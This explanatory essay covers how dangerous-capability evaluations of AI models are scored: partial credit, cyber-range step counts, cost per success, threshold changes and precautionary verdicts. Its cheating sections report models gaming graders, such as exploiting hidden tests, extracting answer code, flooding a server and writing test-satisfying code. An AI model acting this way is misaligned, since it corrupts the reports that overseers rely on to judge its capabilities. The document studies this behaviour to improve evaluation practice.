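| 1% | 7% | about 1,400 |

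Jacob Cohen warned psychologists about this loss in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983). They often split people into high and low scorers at the average. Splitting there loses less information than splitting at any other point, but it still reduces statistical power as much as discarding more than a third of the sample.

The calculation assumes that the whole distribution of scores shifts together. If a model learns one trick that turns a few near-misses into passes, its pass rate might rise from 1% to 3% while its mean score barely changes. Evaluators would then get less warning from the mean than from the pass rate.

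### A ten-step task

Even fairly competent models rarely pass long tasks, because they have to succeed at every step. In a ten-step task where a run ends at the first failed step, a model that succeeds at each step independently with probability *q* completes the task with probability *q*¹⁰. On average, it completes *q* + *q*² + … + *q*¹⁰ steps.

| Success per step (*q*) | Full completion | Mean steps completed | Chance of no passes in ten runs |
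|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 3.6 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 5.9 | 1% |

An evaluator who ran the first two models ten times each would most likely see no passes from either, and might conclude that they were equally incapable, but their step counts differ by half a step on average.

Ten runs wouldn't establish that difference either. The number of completed steps varies a lot from run to run, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.9, so the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 0.7 steps. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator would need roughly 180 runs of each model using step counts, compared with about 2,100 using pass/fail marks.

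### Are sudden abilities a product of the metric?

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of these jumps come from the metric.

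If a model gets credit for a sum only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit leaves its score nearly flat for a long stretch and then raises it steeply. In the table above, which shows the same pattern, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to the completion rate, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how far each was from the correct answer, the improvement appeared gradual. They also chose a harsher metric for image-recognition networks, which made the networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

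The harsh metric may still measure what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a break-in that gets nine tenths of the way may do little harm. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose argument is about whether the underlying skill jumped. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) challenges their argument more directly. It reports tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss (the error that training reduces) fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics.

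The two findings are compatible, since Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that the metric explained every jump. So an evaluator can't assume that a finer-grained score will change smoothly whenever the pass rate jumps. A jump can still be harmful even when the finer score is smooth. In the ten-step task, a modest gain in step reliability takes the model from almost never completing an attack to completing a third of them, and an institution has to respond to the completed attacks. Step counts are useful in practice because they may start to rise earlier than the pass rate.

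### Milestones and checkpoints

Shah and colleagues recommend measuring gradual improvement where possible instead of a binary pass or fail. They give the example of milestones in agent tasks, which Phuong and colleagues used in Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024. Shah and colleagues also explain that developers can't rerun evaluations constantly, so they try to identify when a model is still some distance below a capability threshold, which leaves time to prepare mitigations. Gradual scores suit this practice because a score that stays at zero until the model crosses the threshold gives no early warning.

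In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit on the ten capture-the-flag challenges in their benchmark, DeepRed. The tested model controls one virtual machine and attacks another. The researchers broke a published solution to each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, getting a first foothold and gaining administrator rights. A run's score is the number of checkpoints it completes.

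In preliminary tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no model captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so pass/fail scoring would have given every model a zero. For the main runs, the paper reports only checkpoints, and ten models completed between 5% and 35% of them on average. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was clearly ahead at 35%, and its range of 29% to 44% lies above every other model's. The next four averaged 20% to 22% and their ranges overlap, so their order means little. The study excluded expensive models, so the results don't show how far the best models of the time could get.

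The checkpoints also helped locate the failures. Models made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 actions. Some gained access as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without trying to become administrator, while others kept repeating commands that had already failed.

Partial credit requires more grading, and in DeepRed the grading was hard to automate. Human raters, who at first needed several hours per run, agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's α of 0.82). For the full benchmark, one language model summarised each run and another decided from the summary which checkpoints had been completed. The best of twelve model combinations reached an average κ of 0.72 with the human raters, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the combination using the same runs. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human raters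 was worse than chance whichever model judged them, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the technical evidence.

Finer scores can also reveal gains and losses among runs that all fail. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compared AI agents' runs on ordinary digital tasks, not dangerous ones, with and without a "skill", a package of instructions for the task. A language model scored each run against a checklist. Among the 879 pairs in which both runs failed, the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in 20.9% and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

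Much of what looks like a large effect hidden by the pass/fail marks may be noise. The 0.10 threshold is well above the study's retest floor of 0.037, but the repeatability tests rescored the same logs, so the floor seems to leave out how much an agent's own work varies between runs. Such variation would produce roughly equal numbers of rises and falls, which is close to what Qin and colleagues found. They would need to rerun the agents under the same conditions to find out how many of the score changes came from the skills.

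### A 32-step cyber range

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones provides the clearest case for counting steps in a dangerous-capability evaluation. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected database, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), the mean number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run at any budget completed 22 steps. No model completed every step, so a pass/fail score would have been zero for all seven and would not have shown this improvement.

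Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, as described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Two later sources add open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All of these results used budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run:

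| Model | Mean steps completed (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The step counts show a difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 that the completion counts don't. But the mean step count can mislead. If three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18 to give an overall mean of 22, only about two steps more than Opus 4.6. Most of the six-step gain in the mean therefore came from the three runs that finished, rather than from every run getting six steps further.

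Small differences in completions remain hard to interpret. The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave 3 in 10. The first version of Mythos Preview had 3 completions in 10, and a newer version had 6. Given the binomial intervals for ten runs, even that doubling could easily be chance. There is other evidence that the newer version had improved, because it was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

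The token budget affects both pass/fail results and finer-grained scores. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59% in the seven-model comparison, and Mythos Preview was still progressing when it reached the limit. Comparisons between models therefore need to give each model the same budget.

Once models reliably finish a range, the step count no longer distinguishes them and evaluators need a harder test. In December 2026, UK AISI published results for Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted attack route. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Both Astra models have a 100% pass rate, which hides the fact that GPT-6.2 Astra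 was faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results apply to test conditions in which the institute disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attacks, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The error may have inflated the 100% by removing an early stage of the attack at which some runs would have failed.

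### Expected cost per success

A low pass rate is less reassuring if the attacker can try again cheaply. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that evaluators should also report the expected cost per success, estimated by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. If each run costs *k* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *k*/*p*.

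On a challenge that involved misused cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. On a longer challenge, which required moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The longer challenge therefore cost over four times as much to solve, despite its higher pass rate. Irregular considers both practically solved because many attackers could afford these amounts.

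The expected cost is an average, so an attacker could spend more before succeeding. With a success rate of 1.7%, a 95% chance of at least one success would take 175 runs, or about $670. The estimate is also imprecise when it rests on few successes. A rate of 4.16%, for example, could come from 1 success in 24 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that result is about 0.1% to 21%, or about $190 to $38,000 per success at $40.18 per run.

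The measure suits attackers who can try many targets or retry the same one without consequences. It suits a spy agency much less if a failed attempt would alert the defenders and close off the route, because the agency then needs a high chance of success in the first few attempts. Because prices fall over time, Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs. A real attack may cost more or less than the test, depending on the attacker's tools and the target's defences.

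If a model never succeeds, the ratio is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up. For Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85, so ten failed runs cost about $850. That is a fairly small budget for a serious attacker, and "never completed" doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger one.

Cost can also change when the pass rate stays the same, as it did between the two Astra models on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on another set of hacking challenges cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

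### Steps are not equal

Counting completed steps gives every step equal weight, even if some take longer than others. On The Last Ones, the run that reached 22 of 32 steps completed 69% of them. The researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 hours, only 43% of the 14 hours they then estimated for the full task, because the later steps take longer on average.

Because the steps are not equally hard, a mean step count is also an unreliable guide to the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, a mean of 16 steps would imply full completion in about 22% of runs, and a mean of 22 would imply 46%. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, completed none of its runs, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, completed 30%. With ten runs each, chance could account for either gap, but the stopping points also suggest that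 some steps are especially hard to get past. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it's impossible to tell from the step counts whether a model stalls like this because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

A scoring system from Irregular tries to measure how unequal the steps are. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, experts rate each step of an operation for the difficulty of finding information, avoiding detection, exploiting flaws and so on. If the steps have scores *s*₁ to *s_n* and *orch* is the difficulty of planning the whole operation, the total is

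*orch*/5 + ln[Σ*e*^(*sᵢ*) − (*n* − 1)].

The exponentials make the hardest steps dominate the total. Irregular applied the system to a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian hacking group. Moving to a second machine scored 3.4 and collecting data there scored 0.8, so the move adds about 24 times as much to the sum in the brackets as the data collection does. A simple step count would give each one point. The whole operation scored 5.4, which Irregular classes as medium difficulty, although every step on its own was in the easy range.

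But Irregular calls the scale subjective, and the ratings describe difficulty for people. A model might easily complete a tedious search through thousands of files but get stuck on a step that a person would do without thinking. Irregular therefore recommends publishing the score for every step alongside the total.

### When progress stops short of the harm

A model can earn more partial credit than earlier models without completing the most dangerous step. ExploitBench, a test that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Each task has a series of milestones, from triggering the flawed code and reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. But it reached the final milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the most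 capable models reached it on an average of 20.

Someone who saw only the 32% might think that Kimi K3 was a third of the way to a working attack. Someone who saw only the zero might miss that it had overtaken its predecessor. Both numbers are needed, and neither says how much more capability the last milestone requires. (Zero in 41 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.)

When the steps of a task must be completed in order, getting stuck on an early step can also hide an ability to do later ones. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so its result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Evaluators could start some runs past that point to test the later steps.

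Checkpoints can also miss progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took theirs from published solutions, which may leave out intermediate steps or describe only one of several workable routes. They had chosen challenges with a single path and found no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand. Nobody planted a route in Zero Energy, so listing the steps in advance would be much harder. A model that devised a new attack could get little credit until the attack succeeded.

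### The weights are part of the decision rule

When the parts of a task don't have to come in order, the evaluator must decide how much each is worth. This choice is part of the decision rule because changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two answers, as it did for the virology answers in the first section. Equal weights also reflect a judgement, such as that a missing citation matters as much as a missing reagent. With ten equally weighted criteria, a laboratory protocol that can't work because it misses one decisive criterion could still score 90%.

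An evaluator should set the weight of each criterion before seeing the results and publish the score for each one. Readers who disagree with the weights can then recalculate the totals.

The score also depends on how finely the task is divided. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. If one milestone contains two steps and another contains six, completing either adds one point to a milestone count, but a step count rises by two for the first and six for the second.

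### Fine scales can still fail

A scale with many possible values helps only if the grader uses them. The new version of Mistral gave nearly every research proposal the same score even though its scale allowed many, and checklists can also give the same score to attempts that differ in quality. Qin and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and compared one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at each task. In 58 of the 74 pairs they could score, both attempts got the same checklist score. The logs often didn't contain enough evidence to decide whether a requirement had been met. In one pair, both attempts met all three listed requirements, and only the official pass/fail test detected that one attempt was wrong.

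More detailed scoring also adds little when models already complete the tasks. UK AISI uses a suite of shorter hacking tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, even though the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks to keep results comparable across models. Without that cap, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate the estimate.

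Finer scoring also does not remove bias. Suppose a model completes 2 of 10 checkpoints in every run, and the grader wrongly credits 15% of the checkpoints the model missed. The score will average 3.2 instead of 2, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds. If a stricter grader wrongly credits only 5% of the missed checkpoints, the average falls to 2.4, and the model appears to complete almost one checkpoint fewer even though its performance is the same.

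In this example, the pass/fail mark is more robust than the graded score. A false pass would occur only if the grader credited all eight missed checkpoints in the same run, which would almost never happen if its errors were independent. Graded scores therefore need the same ranking and calibration tests as any other grader's output. When Qin and colleagues replaced their grader with Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checklist scores had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the old ones. Where possible, a program should record milestones directly, for example by checking whether the model has obtained a specific password.

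### When to report both marks

A report that supports a safety decision should include the number of full passes, because partial progress can rise even when no attack is completed. It should add a graded score when fewer than about one attempt in ten passes, since pass/fail results then keep at most about a third of the information in that score. If around half of the attempts pass and attempts are easy to run, running 60% more of them gives about the same precision as a graded score, without having to write and validate checkpoints.

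Pass rate and mean steps completed can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always stops after five steps of a ten-step attack, while model B completes the attack in three runs out of ten and stops after two steps in the other seven. A has the higher mean, 5.0 steps against 4.4, but only B ever completes the attack, and an attacker who can retry would choose B. The mean alone would make A look more dangerous, whereas reporting how many runs reached each step shows the difference. If one step is decisive, such as running the attacker's code in ExploitBench, the report should separately state how many runs reached it. The report should also give the token budget and cost of each run, so that readers can judge what repeated attempts would take.

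## Changes in what counts as a pass and in the verdict

A pass rate can also change because someone has redefined a pass, even if every attempt and every score stays the same. The simplest redefinition is a new pass mark. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *EverydayBench*, the test of ordinary digital work with an overall cut of 85%. They took 1,463 stored runs from 19 configurations (a model, the software it runs in and its reasoning effort) and moved only the overall cut:

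| Overall cut | Runs that pass | Rank correlation with the configurations' order at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0.868 |

This shifts only the threshold, and the ranking of the configurations hardly changes up to 90%. The ranking is less stable at 95%, where two configurations pass no tasks.

Moving the cut does not change how runs rank by score, but it can change how configurations rank by pass rate, because each configuration's pass rate changes by the number of its scores that lie between the old and new cuts. At a cut of 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61 of the 77 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 57. They tied at 38 when the cut was 85%, and at 90% Astra led by 26 to 23. The order reversed without any new attempts, though gaps this small are weak evidence that either model is better.

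Changing the pass mark is most misleading when it happens between the evaluations of two models. GPT-5.5 at high effort passed 39% of the tasks at the 75% pass mark, and Astra passed 34% at the 90% pass mark. An evaluator who raised the pass mark from 75% to 90% between the two evaluations would report a decline, although Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 at every pass mark in the table.

Changing the minimum score for each component is a rule change (see the first section), but here it affects far fewer results than changing the overall cut. Raising the minimum from 3 to 4 removes 43 passes, and abolishing it adds 5, while raising the overall cut from 85% to 90% removes 195. The size of a change in the pass rate is therefore a poor guide to what kind of change caused it.

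What counts as a pass can also change without anyone editing the scoring rule. *EverydayBench* checks claims against the live web pages that an agent cites, which change over time. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs, the mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Fresh runs a month apart showed no systematic decline. Rescoring old answers here would therefore make the old model look worse than it was and exaggerate any improvement, although rescoring is usually the right response to a new grader.

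Some changes redefine a pass more thoroughly. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. (OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format wasn't the only difference.)

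### Whether cheating counts as a pass

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by treating cheating in three ways. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate comes from a curve in which the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

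log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* − *b* log *t*.

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours. It is 50% when log *t* = *a*/*b*, so the horizon is *e*^(*a*/*b*) hours. A few changed marks on the longest tasks can multiply the horizon, because any shift they cause in *a*/*b* is exponentiated.

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

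| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Raising the pass mark and counting cheating as failure are different decision rules. An automatic grader can give the same score to an attempt that steals the answer and one that solves the task, in which case a higher pass mark fails both or neither. Counting cheating as failure separates them by how the model got the answer, which the score doesn't show.

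In a table of flips, though, changing from the most lenient treatment of cheating to the strictest would look like a threshold shift, because it only turns passes into failures, as a higher pass mark would. A reader could recognise the rule change only from the transcripts or from a label on each attempt that involved cheating.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, passing honestly twice, cheating successfully five times and failing three times. Its pass rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator drops the cheated attempts (two of the remaining five), and 70% if cheating counts as success. An evaluator who uses 20% as an estimate of what the model could do honestly assumes that, without the exploit, it would have failed all five of the attempts on which it cheated. Using 40% assumes that it would have passed them at the same rate as the other five, and using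 70% assumes that it would have passed them all.

METR doesn't consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Dropping the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The intervals understate the uncertainty because each is calculated using only one treatment of cheating.

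### Passes gained by exploiting the grader

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used an AI tool to search its older evaluation logs for cheating and checked the successful cases by hand. In their December 2025 summary, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds an answer it shouldn't have access to, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grader without doing the intended task. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the logs on the hacking benchmark Cybench, about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model must attack a server through a specified known flaw.

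The CVE-Bench cases show that a grader can correctly detect an outcome without measuring the intended capability. In one task, CAISI wanted GPT-4o to write a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, GPT-4o flooded the server with endless random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server responded, so it passed the attempt, but the pass was no evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw.

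Averages over all models can hide a larger effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five passes in which the model had written code to satisfy the tests instead of properly fixing the bug. All five came from o4-mini, so they make up 0.2% of all logs but 1% of o4-mini's. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models tested, succeeded by finding flags or published solutions online. A rise in the pass rate from one generation to the next may therefore be partly due to models getting better at finding the answers.

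CAISI's figures are lower bounds for models released by 2025, and the review may have missed cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, though none succeeded. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that evaluators can't assume the effect is still small.

The tool that looks for cheating is also a grader with a decision threshold. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers and then removing false positives, combining the scores of several reviewer models, and telling the reviewers the intended solution. Each choice affects how many attempts the tool flags. If flagged attempts count as failures, a more sensitive reviewer lowers the pass rate even if the tested model and the original grader stay the same.

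CAISI also rewrote its instructions to the tested models. The CVE-Bench instructions now state that disabling the server without using the specified flaw counts as a failure, and they explicitly allow models to download the target's source code. Such a revision can turn some former passes into failures, and the model may also try a different approach. Evaluators can isolate the first effect by marking the old transcripts by the new rule. To measure the second, they have to run the model under both sets of instructions and mark all the attempts by the same rule.

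CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard cheating attempts when they are rare and have an automated judge mark them as failures when they are common. Both treatments are reasonable, but switching as cheating becomes more common would change the scoring rule partway through a series of evaluations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating attempts as failures instead of discarding them reduces the estimated horizon from 71 hours to 11. It is safer to choose one treatment in advance and also report the results under the alternatives.

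CAISI's *Background* argues that evaluators should judge a pass by what they intended, whether or not the model understood that intent. Otherwise, models that follow the spirit of the instructions are at a disadvantage. In a hacking evaluation, however, finding a flaw in the test environment may take skill that an attacker could use. If evaluators report attempts that exploit such flaws as a separate category, they keep this evidence without mixing it with evidence of the skill the task was designed to measure.

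### The same results, a different verdict

The institution can also change its verdict without new results, by moving its capability threshold or changing the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of *T* and testing gives an interval from *L* to *U* for the model's true pass rate. An institution that acts only on a demonstrated capability will act if *L* > *T*, while one that acts unless it can rule the capability out will act if *U* ≥ *T*. The two rules give opposite verdicts whenever *T* lies inside the interval.

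Here are two invented models with the same pass rate:

| | Passes | Exact 95% interval | Verdict at *T* = 15% | Verdict at *T* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | demonstrated | ruled out |
| Model B | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | uncertain | uncertain |

Lowering *T* while keeping the burden of proof the same is a threshold shift, since it can only add models to those that need protections. A new burden of proof can be a rule change, because A ranks above B by the lower limit but below B by the upper limit. An institution that requires proof of danger before restricting a model would restrict only A at a threshold of 15%, while one that restricts every model not shown to be safe would restrict only B at a threshold of 50%.

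In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and replaced its four risk levels with two capability levels, High and Critical. Results that once put a model at "Medium" would now put it below High. A reader who compared only the labels could wrongly conclude that the model was less capable.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution. It hadn't determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. By contrast, OpenAI's 2026 description of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity is a claim about what the model can do. A count of models "at or above High" would therefore combine models that have demonstrated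 a capability with models whose developers couldn't rule it out.

A new protection is also not enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, because a developer may add protections without reaching that verdict. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, yet it introduced protections against both risks. When discussing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic accepted that evaluations may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

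Evidence from outside a test can settle a question that the test leaves open, as it did in METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's data were compatible with a time horizon of anywhere from a few hours to hundreds of hours. But METR believed that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

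### Precaution and comparability

The case for precaution starts from the unequal costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *M* the cost of leaving such a model unprotected and *R* the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the protections work, they are worthwhile on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means

*p* > *R*/(*R* + *M*).

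If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as imposing a needless restriction, protections are justified whenever the probability of danger is above about 5%. Waiting for proof would then be a mistake in most important cases.

Proof of danger may also be impossible to obtain, because nobody can ethically test whether a model enables someone to make and release a biological weapon. Evaluators test parts of the process, so if restrictions require proof, a developer can always point to an untested step. The precautionary standard instead gives the developer a reason to run better tests, because inconclusive ones lead to restrictions.

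The main objection is that "cannot rule out" depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. If a developer tests a model ten times, as with B, and then extends the test to 100 attempts with the same pass rate, the verdict at a 50% threshold changes from "cannot rule out" to "ruled out". A benchmark can also become too easy to rule anything out, even for a model that is no more capable than the last. A series of such verdicts over several years would mix progress in AI with improvements or declines in testing.

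This objection is a strong reason not to use the verdicts to measure a trend, but a much weaker reason not to use them to decide on protections. A developer that changes its standard can make the verdicts comparable by applying the old and new standards to both models. It can also add intermediate thresholds for things it can measure, such as how quickly people complete a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds while designing the evaluation, and choosing thresholds that let experts agree on whether a result exceeds them. Otherwise, people start arguing about what counts as dangerous after they have seen the score.

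### What a report must publish

Readers can tell these changes apart only if developers publish more than a pass rate and a verdict. The most detailed reporting standard for this purpose is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with feedback from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The table compares some of them with what a reader needs to interpret a change:

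| What to publish | What it helps readers to check | What STREAM requires |
|---|---|---|
| The mark for every item and attempt, with stable item numbers | Whether flips go one way or both | Summary statistics; it encourages showing the full distribution |
| The grader's exact version and prompt | Whether the grader changed | The base model, any modifications, an example prompt and any validation |
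| The pass mark, with results at nearby marks | Whether the cut explains the change | The scoring method and deviations from the recommended one |
| Every exclusion, with its reason and number | Whether the set of counted attempts changed | How evaluators chose a subset of items, and the effect of refusals where relevant |
| Retests of the old condition | Whether the change exceeds ordinary variation | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
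| The capability threshold and burden of proof, with their dates | Whether the verdict changed without new results | Score ranges that would indicate or exclude a capability, and what would have changed the conclusion |

STREAM is strongest on the verdict. To get full credit, a report must state whether the developer set its score ranges before or after the evaluation, and whether it registered in advance what would change its conclusion. In one example STREAM gives, a score below 60% is strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and means more testing is needed. Readers can then see that the test is meant to rule a capability out and can't establish it.

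The standard is weaker on changes over time. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to cover a single document, so two reports could each satisfy every criterion and still be impossible to compare. Developers could name the grader and give a confidence interval in both reports without showing how the new grader would have marked the old answers. No criterion specifically requires the number of attempts dropped for cheating, although METR's results show how much that can matter. A short supplement for repeated evaluations could require developers to rescore an anchor set, rerun the old condition and list every change since the last report.

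Developers' reports fell short even of the existing standard, STREAM. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, but none stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions. The reports predate STREAM, so they don't show how developers responded to it. The assessment required judgement, and all three assessors had helped to write the standard.

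Publishing item-level marks carries little risk if the items are identified only by number, since the marks don't reveal the questions. Transcripts are more sensitive but more useful. SWE-bench keeps logs of leaderboard submissions, so outsiders could measure the effect of a loophole after its discovery. CAISI learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they had run the benchmark without internet access, while its own agents had been online. For dangerous material, STREAM lets a developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same body could store the answers and mark them again whenever the grader or the definition of a pass changes.
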